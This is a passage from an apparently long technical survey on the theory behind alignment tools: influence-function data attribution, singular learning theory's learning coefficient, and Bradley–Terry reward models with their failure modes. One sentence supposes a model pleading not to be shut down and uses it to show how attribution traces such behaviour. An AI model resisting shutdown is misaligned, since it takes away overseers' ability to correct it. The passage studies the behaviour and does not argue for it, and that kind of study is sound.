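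Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, started from the EK-FAC answer and improved it with a few hundred iterative steps. The rank correlation with retraining rose to around 0.5 in many settings, and often to 0.6 when they averaged scores from several trained models. EK-FAC makes extra simplifications for convolutional layers, and on an image classifier with such layers the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. They also tested a fine-tuned GPT-2, which required 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

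They also found that low-curvature directions carry much of the useful information. Damping suppresses these directions most, so treating $\lambda$ as a harmless numerical setting is risky.

Correlations with retraining have risen from near zero in 2022 to 0.5 or 0.6, probably mainly because the tests differ. Leaving out half the data changes a model much more than leaving out one example, and averaging over runs removes much of the chance variation between them. Ranking effects correctly is also a weaker requirement than predicting their sizes correctly. Hong and colleagues report that earlier work on removing groups of examples found high rank correlations alongside possibly large absolute errors.

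Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how the distribution of outputs across runs depends on the dataset. This can pick out examples that change the spread of outputs a lot, whether or not they change the average. *f-INE* (2025) also defines influence over a distribution of runs, after finding that scores from influence functions and two related methods change when the training data are shuffled.

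Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every update of a training run. Their derivation doesn't need convexity. It is a more satisfying justification than damping because it starts from how people train networks. But the result describes a limit, so someone still has to check how close a real training run comes to it.

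### A controlled test against keyword search

None of these tests shows whether the top-ranked examples taught the model the behaviour in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

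The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a collection of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with TrackStar, which uses a different approximation of the curvature, and with a method that ignores curvature. Their baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no information about the model.

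To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by the difference between each one's influence on a correct sentence and its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. In the largest models, the best methods did well on sentences like "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. That share was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26%, depending on the training corpus.

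Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because the correct and wrong sentences differ only in a word like "himself", so searching for that word is enough. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts is partly due to the test, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country's name, which reduces the search to that name. It did much better when ranking by the correct sentence alone. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, keyword search beat TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact.

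The low scores for facts are hard to interpret. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models had evidently learned most of the facts from something else. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. The model may have learned the answer from some of the sentences that mentioned only one, in which case ranking them highly was correct.

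K-FAC was the most consistent method overall, and the method without curvature was the weakest, which fits the earlier results. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed. Their ranking also requires a matched wrong sentence, which a researcher studying an ordinary reply doesn't have. Without that sentence, the ranking still worked for two of the grammatical phenomena and for facts, but not for reflexives or words like "anymore".

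### When a new target is enough

Although the PBRF replaced the original target after the estimator had failed, it is a respectable replacement because anyone can calculate it on a small network by ordinary training, and the estimator can be wrong about it, as the LeNet ranking shows. However, Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that the influence function formula would be its first-order approximation, so high agreement mainly confirms that the linearisation and the solver work. Borrowing the theory is still justified only if separate evidence shows that the PBRF serves the original purpose.

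Ranking training examples by influence is enough for some purposes. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs a list that puts likely errors near the top, and can then check them by hand. Bae and colleagues found the PBRF suitable for this. Someone who wants to know where a model's plea not to be shut down came from can also use the ranking to choose which texts to read first, as long as they base their conclusions on the texts rather than the ranking.

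Switching to the PBRF doesn't show whether the plea would disappear if those texts were deleted and the model retrained. It has the same limitation when used to pay authors according to how much their work contributed, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair compensation. A developer who wants to rely on influence scores for such decisions should first delete the top-ranked texts from a small model's training data, retrain with several seeds, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after deleting the same number of texts chosen by keyword search.

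## Checking an assumption of unlimited data: singular learning theory

The influence function formula requires an invertible Hessian, which researchers get by adding damping. Singular learning theory instead covers the case where the Hessian has no inverse. This removes one unrealistic assumption, but the theory's main results hold in the limit of unlimited data, so it is unclear how well they describe a network trained on a finite dataset.

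### Regular and singular models

Classical large-sample statistics assumes that one parameter setting is best and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. Under these assumptions, the Bayesian posterior (the updated probabilities of the parameter settings) shrinks to a narrow bell curve around the best setting as data accumulate. A model is *regular* if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move. A model that fails either condition is *singular*.

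A network with two weights that outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ is already singular. Suppose the correct output is always zero. The expected loss above the minimum is then proportional to $(w_1 w_2)^2$, so every setting with $w_1 = 0$ or $w_2 = 0$ minimizes the loss, and these settings form a cross. Moving along either arm doesn't change the output, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction. At the origin, where the arms meet, it is zero in every direction.

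Larger networks have many such directions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes one for ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning compares regions of parameter space by their *free energy*. To get it, average the probability of the data over all the parameters in the region, weighted by the prior, and take the negative logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. With $n$ training examples, Watanabe's formula, in the form given by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, is

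$$F_n = n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_P(1).$$

$L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss at the best parameters in the region, so the first term measures misfit. The next two penalize complexity, and the last stays bounded as $n$ grows. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$ and the multiplicity $m$ is 1. In a singular model, $\lambda$ can be much smaller than $d/2$.

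Both numbers come from the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume becomes proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda} (-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$. For the regular loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. For $(w_1 w_2)^2$ on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area is

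$$V(\epsilon) = 4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right),$$

so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. If $\epsilon$ is one millionth, the near-perfect settings fill 0.8% of the square. For the regular loss they fill 0.00008%.

With a million examples, the regular model's penalty is $\log n = 13.8$. The singular model's penalty is $13.8/2 - \log 13.8$, or about 4.3.

We can calculate the free energy in this example directly. With a uniform prior on the square, and ignoring noise in the data, it is 1.23 at a hundred examples and 4.96 at a million, compared with 0.78 and 4.28 for the formula's penalty. The difference comes from the bounded term and matters less as the penalty grows. But this is an easy case, with only two parameters. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on the theory's limits, warns that for networks with many parameters the errors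 at finite data could be very large, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters.

The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly between solutions, which researchers call a phase transition. Suppose solution A's loss per example is 0.001 lower than solution B's, but B's learning coefficient is lower by 10. B has the lower free energy until $0.001\,n$ exceeds $10 \log n$, at about 117,000 examples, and then the posterior moves to A.

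### What the theory still assumes

Singular learning theory doesn't require a single best parameter setting, but it does require certain conditions on the loss and the data. The loss must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. Another condition, relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best parameter settings make the same predictions, so it fails if two settings tie for the lowest average loss but make different errors. This condition holds automatically if the model is well-specified, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

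The theory also assumes a Bayesian learner. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant. Starting from (0.9, 0.3), it ends near (0.85, 0), and it reaches the crossing only if the two weights start out equal in size. The posterior doesn't depend on a starting point. Its density along each arm is roughly inversely proportional to the distance from the crossing, so it is highest near the crossing, which gradient descent almost always misses.

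In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) doesn't think this gap is a serious problem, because he regards gradient descent as empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. A commenter replied that the difference matters much more than many people realise, citing networks that sometimes memorise modular addition (adding, then keeping the remainder after division) even though they could have learned a general method.

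### The dispute over generalisation

Skalse's main objection, which would stand even if networks were perfectly Bayesian, is that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. He says classical theory already explains generalisation from unlimited data, but with limited data it depends on which functions the network tends to learn, and so on the prior and on how parameters map to functions. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both. A low learning coefficient means that many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, which doesn't make the resulting function simple in any ordinary sense.

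Lau and colleagues constructed an example that illustrates his point. Their model has one parameter, $w$, between 0 and 1, and outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ copies its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the true function is $f_2$, the loss near $w = 0$ rises only as $w^{16}$, so the learning coefficient is 1/16. If the true function is $f_1$, the loss near $w = 1$ is quadratic and the coefficient is 1/2. At a million examples, the penalty is 0.9 for the lookup table and 6.9 for copying, so the lookup table is easier to learn in this model.

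Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He distinguished the question of how a model with too many parameters *can* generalise from the question of why neural networks in particular *do*. He thought the theory came close to answering the first, apart from open questions about whether the limit of unlimited data is appropriate, how the posterior relates to gradient descent, and whether the variance condition holds. He said the existing results were far from answering the second. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory explained more than it did.

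They still disagreed about where to look for the answer. Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions, whereas Murfet valued the theory's link between the learning coefficient and generalisation error. But Skalse agreed that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, and both expected the theory to help with phase transitions. A theorem specifically about neural networks would help settle the matter, but the mathematics is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still deals with quite shallow networks.

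### Turning the coefficient into a measurement

To study phase transitions, researchers need a number they can calculate at each stage of training. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best parameters anywhere in the space, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that researchers rarely have those parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a *local learning coefficient*, which uses only the volume near a particular solution $w^*$.

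Solutions with the same loss can have different local coefficients. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Near (1, 0) it rises as the fourth power of $w_2$, which gives a coefficient of 1/4. Near (0, 1) it rises as the square of $w_1$, which gives 1/2. With a million examples, Bayesian learning favours the neighbourhood of (1, 0) by about 32 to 1, apart from a constant factor.

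To estimate the coefficient, Lau and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take many small random steps. Each step adds noise, moves downhill on a small batch of data, and pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$. Ideally, this draws samples from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

They average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$:

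$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$, usually $1/\log n$, controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses.

A single parameter with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ shows why this works. Without the pull towards $w^*$, the samples have variance $1/(n\beta h)$, so their average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for any curvature $h$. The same calculation gives 1/4 for a loss of $w^4$ and 0 for a parameter that has no effect on the loss. The estimator therefore adds up the contributions that the theory assigns to each kind of direction.

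With the pull included, a quadratic direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

With a million examples and $\gamma = 1$, a direction with a curvature of 0.000014 contributes only 1/4. Setting $\gamma$ to 100 raises the curvature needed for that contribution to 0.0014. The strength of the pull, $\gamma$, determines which weakly curved directions still count, much as damping does in influence functions.

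Users must also choose the step size, the batch size, the number of steps and how many early samples to discard. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't move far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation fails. They recommend sampling until the loss stops rising, and using a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 if sampling goes wrong. A negative estimate can mean that $w^*$ isn't near a minimum, or that the sampler has moved to a region with lower loss.

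Watanabe proved that an estimator of this form becomes correct on average as the amount of data grows, provided the sampling is exact and from a bounded region. Furman and Lau point out that this guarantee no longer applies when sampling uses small batches, so they had to check the estimates by experiment.

### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their parameters have the same kinds of crossings and flat directions as the two-weight network. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients, so researchers can check their estimates against known values.

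Furman and Lau randomly generated such networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values. The estimator's inventors had previously presented it only as a complexity measure inspired by the learning coefficient. The estimates also followed Aoyagi's values when ordinary training had found the parameters. Lau and colleagues list 545 of these experiments, with up to 50,000 sampling steps each, and report that some others failed when the sampler became unstable.

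In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) found a weakness in this comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, but the earlier tests picked solutions at random, so the values taken as true were only lower bounds. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead generated solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They could do this in networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 for more typical ones.

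Of the five samplers they compared, the standard one was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. RMSPropSGLD, a version that adapts its steps to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although it overestimated at typical solutions. It also fails visibly when the steps are too large, whereas the standard sampler can return a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

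Hitchcock and Hoogland don't have a theorem that explains why local sampling works. Proofs that such samplers converge usually limit how fast the gradient can grow, and the gradient exceeds that limit in linear networks with more than one layer. In the two-weight network, for example, it grows as the cube of the weights. Good results on linear networks are evidence that the samplers can handle some kinds of degeneracy, but nobody knows the correct values to check them against in deep nonlinear networks.

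When the true learning coefficient is unknown, researchers check estimates by comparing them across networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers with different settings, using five seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most networks had reached zero training loss. This suggests that the estimates reflect something real about gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the learning coefficient causes better generalisation.

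### What the estimates found in language models

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the method to attention heads in a small language model. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure one head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code.

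They tracked these refined coefficients through the training of a two-layer model. When they clustered the curves automatically, the clusters matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had lower coefficients than heads that memorise common token sequences. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what came after it.

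The model had two induction heads with nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but when the coefficients were measured on code, one head's was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn, and the examples where performance fell most without this head tended to involve more punctuation and syntax. This is modest evidence, since they judged it partly by looking at examples, but the prediction could have failed. They trust the order of their estimates more than the absolute values.

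In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints. The model's task was to close nested brackets in the right order. They used only interventions to identify 26 components that carry out the task. They then measured the geometry around all 144 of the model's components and compared it with the effect of disabling each one.

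The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull, so Ji and colleagues restricted their samples to a region where the predictions barely changed. There, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and at one representative setting the first correction beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate was therefore a count of directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold set by the user's settings. Because the curvatures had no gap between large and small, the count kept growing as the threshold fell, without levelling off.

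At the final checkpoint, the estimates ranked components in much the same order as the effects of disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling it, after adjusting for overall trends such as the model's loss. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement reflected a shared trend. The count of curved directions was more specific to each component. It correlated at 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it, so it is a poor detector of the mechanism under study. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other mechanisms might behave differently.

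### Theorem or useful measurement

The applied work relies mainly on a measurement that the theorems inspired. No step from the free energy formula to an attention head's coefficient has a complete proof, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say that even their experiments on linear networks fall outside the theorem's setting. In Pythia-1B, the theory's distinctive correction for directions in which the loss rises more slowly or quickly than a parabola contributed almost nothing to the estimate. Ji and colleagues have worked out what this estimator calculates in practice, roughly as Bae and colleagues did for influence functions.

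Even so, the theory explains why the excess loss should be multiplied by $n\beta$, and it provides exact values that have exposed faulty samplers. An improvised measure of flatness would have no exact values to check against. The induction heads also provide some evidence of successful prediction. But much of the supporting work comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers, so the mixed results of Ji and colleagues, who work at a different university, deserve particular weight.

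Someone who uses the estimates to follow training should check that they keep the same order when the step size and $\gamma$ change, and that the sampler stays where the model's predictions are preserved. The natural baseline is a direct count of curved directions, and if it gives the same answer, the researcher can use that simpler explanation. Neither measurement can establish that training will avoid a misaligned solution, because the theorem about which solution a learner favors applies to a Bayesian learner with enough data, and nobody has shown that a large language model trained by gradient descent behaves like one.

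## Checking that the model can be true: preference models behind reward learning

The guarantees behind reward models also depend on a well-specified model of how people choose between two answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. 300 judgments can be enough to refute it, but developers have still used it to train successful language models.

### From choice probabilities to a training loss

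In the Bradley–Terry model, an item with worth $p_i$ beats one with worth $p_j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each worth as $e^{r}$ turns it into a score that can be any number. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, the rule becomes

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

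Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%.

The reward model computes $r$. Suppose people have judged $n$ pairs, and call the winner of each pair $y^+$ and the loser $y^-$. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that make this product as large as possible, which is the same as minimising

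$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

This is the training loss. Each step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to how far the predicted probability of that outcome fell short of 1. Pairs that the network already predicts correctly with confidence therefore have little effect.

Christiano and colleagues used this loss for their video clips, scoring each clip by the sum of the rewards at its steps. They counted a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped pairs that people could not compare. The formula implies that mistakes disappear as the gap between two clips' scores grows, but people are sometimes careless even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula an approximation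 that often works well. Practitioners would probably have found the loss on their own, because fitting the formula amounts to training a two-way classifier, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

### What maximum likelihood guarantees

If people really choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, more comparisons should bring the estimated scores closer to the true ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$ satisfy

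$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^\star \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that errors count only in directions where the compared responses differ. If no two of them differ in politeness, the theorem does not bound the error in the politeness weight.

This is a problem because developers use the scores to choose responses. For any number of comparisons $n$, Zhu and colleagues can construct a problem with four possible responses in which the highest-scoring one is worse than the best by at least 0.1 on average. A response that annotators have rarely seen may get a high score by luck, and picking the highest score tends to select such responses. Their remedy is pessimism, which subtracts more from a response's score the less evidence there is about it. In the four-response problem, the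 shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Classical results about the Bradley–Terry model also require each item to be compared many times. Sun and colleagues describe a public contest between 130 language models that averaged more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each response only once. The network can still learn because it scores responses from their features, so a judgment about one response carries over to similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that its scores approach the true ones, up to an additive constant, as the data grow. The proof requires that the true reward is a smooth function of the features and that few comparisons are very one-sided. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that every response has a true score.

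### A check with three responses

The Bradley–Terry odds that A beats B are $p_A/p_B$, so the odds for a chain of comparisons multiply:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_C} = \frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \frac{p_B}{p_C}.$$

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Both have odds of 4 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

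With 100 judgments per pair, the gap between 94% and 70% is about 4.6 standard errors on the log-odds scale, allowing for the uncertainty in all three percentages, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 20 judgments per pair, the gap is only about two standard errors. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per pair of clips, so 300 such judgments would take less than half an hour, though long texts would take longer. Ordinary preference datasets rarely have repeated judgments of the same pair, so someone has to pay for these separately.

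Small changes to the formula don't remove the conflict with the observed 70%. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, requires about 95% instead of 94%. Assuming that 10% of answers are random lowers the requirement to about 92%, and no constant rate of random answers could lower it below 80%, because A leads C by more than it leads B. An observed 85% would refute the Bradley–Terry model, but a model with a different curve could still fit. The observed 70% rules out every model in which each response has a single score and a larger gap between scores makes the choice more predictable.

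Pooling people with different values is enough to produce these numbers, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose 70% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C; 10% rank them B, C, A; 10% rank them C, A, B; and 10% rank them C, B, A. In the pooled data, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time.

A single person can also produce them, for example by judging A against B on accuracy, B against C on tone, and A against C on length. So can labelling errors, if they are more common for some pairs, such as two long technical answers that are hard to check. The check shows that the model is false, but identifying the cause requires knowing who made each judgment and why.

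### What the fit converges to when the model is false

Training still returns a score for every response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are as close to the real ones as the model can get. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

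For the 80%, 80% and 70% example, the fitted model predicts 68%, 68% and 82% if all pairs are equally common. If annotators compare A with C ten times as often as each other pair, it predicts 62%, 62% and 72%. Even with unlimited data, the result depends on how often the developer has each pair compared.

Pukdee and colleagues also show how a developer can make the model true by design. If the winner and loser of each pair come independently from two sources, one "good" and one "bad", the formula fits exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad source is. This score measures how the two sources differ, but someone still has to show that people care about that difference.

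In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a reward model trained on such judgments scores responses in order of their Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, response pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

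Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model puts B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. The model predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. With the same annotator preferences, A would come first if C were removed from the pool, or if annotators compared A with B ten times as often as each other pair.

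Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and their favourite wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out. Each comparison counts the same, even though a few students lose something important and the rest are spared only a small annoyance. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to recover how responses rank by average benefit. Ordinary preference learning does recover this ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The example violates this condition because opinions about the grants differ far more than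 opinions about other advice.

They also found the effect in real data, using a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets of judgments preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so for 4%, but it predicted which response people found more helpful no better than chance.

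Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a false model of choice does damage in methods that infer a person's goals from their actions. A standard assumption in these methods is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. They call a model robust to a particular error if it still leads to a reward function equivalent to the true one, for example one with the same best policies. This happens exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some equivalent reward function. If annotators are all twice as decisive as the formula assumes, the learned scores are twice as large as they should be, but in the right order. Skalse and Abate's definition covers only data that the assumed model could have generated, so it doesn't apply to the 80%, 80% and 70% example.

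### Why the import succeeded anyway

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If a developer samples 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response is kept.

To test whether the Bradley–Terry model is necessary, they compared it with a classifier that ignores the pairing. The classifier learns to label every winner as good and every loser as bad, and its confidence that a response is good serves as the score. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with three open language models, each in two versions. Existing reward models labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, and also scored the response that each method picked as the best of 500. The classifiers usually did better, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of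 the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry rule, up to a scaling of the scores, so Bradley–Terry was the correct choice model. It still performed worse than a cruder model in most conditions, which is fairly strong evidence that the formula isn't what makes reward learning work. But these annotators all shared one underlying score, so the experiments couldn't show the problems that come from pooling judgments from people who disagree.

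The theory did suggest a useful experiment. It doesn't require the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which should make them easier to label correctly. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when two responses to the same prompt were very similar. But their simulated annotators were designed to be more accurate when the difference in quality was larger, and real people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question.

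The claim that only the order matters is weaker for reinforcement learning, which Sun and colleagues did not test. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal result:

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take three responses that are equally likely at the start, with $\tau = 1$. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the trained model gives the best one 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, it gives the same response more than 99.9% of the time. The order hasn't changed, but the behaviour has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns more generally that fitting a reward to comparisons and then using it to train a policy may give suboptimal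 policies.

Reward over-optimisation is stronger evidence against the claim, because it suggests that the learned scores put responses in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation against a learned reward continued. If the learned scores ranked every response correctly, this could not happen with best-of-500 selection, or with the ideal result of reinforcement learning above. So the scores must misrank some of the responses that heavy optimisation finds. This failure need not come from the choice formula, since the same kind of failure occurs in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, where the formula is true.

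A better explanation is probably that developers need little from the ranking. The penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those annotators have judged, and Zhu and colleagues see it as a form of pessimism. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. People may also agree enough on most pairs they see for any sensible scoring method to work.

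Commercial success is a weak test of the rest, because a company that checks a new model by asking users which of two answers they prefer pools votes in much the same way as the reward model did. The students who never heard about the grants would barely affect the result.

### Replacing the model

One alternative is a general preference model, which doesn't score responses individually but takes two together and predicts which one people will prefer. It can therefore represent all the examples above, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But comparing every pair among 500 responses takes 124,750 predictions, whereas ranking them by score takes only 500 scores.

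A model without scores also leaves nothing to maximise. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people prefer. The goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Game theory guarantees that one exists if the set of responses is finite and policies may choose at random. In the example with a 60% and a 40% group, this policy always answers A. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, it gives each response a third of the time.

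A isn't obviously the better answer in the first case, because 40% of people rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, states axioms that a good rule should satisfy and checks which rules satisfy them. One axiom is that a response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote should come first. Another is that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Borda count fails both, the second as shown by the effect of removing C. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies all of a short list of such axioms, so a developer has to decide which ones to give up, even with a more accurate model of choice.

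Siththaranjan and colleagues still score responses, but they predict a range of scores for each one. The range should be wide where annotators disagree or judge by different criteria. In one version, the response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method could therefore detect the mixture without any information about which criterion each judgment used. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range reduced the preference for harmful responses from 25% to 20% in that version and to 13% in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They measured these effects on the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

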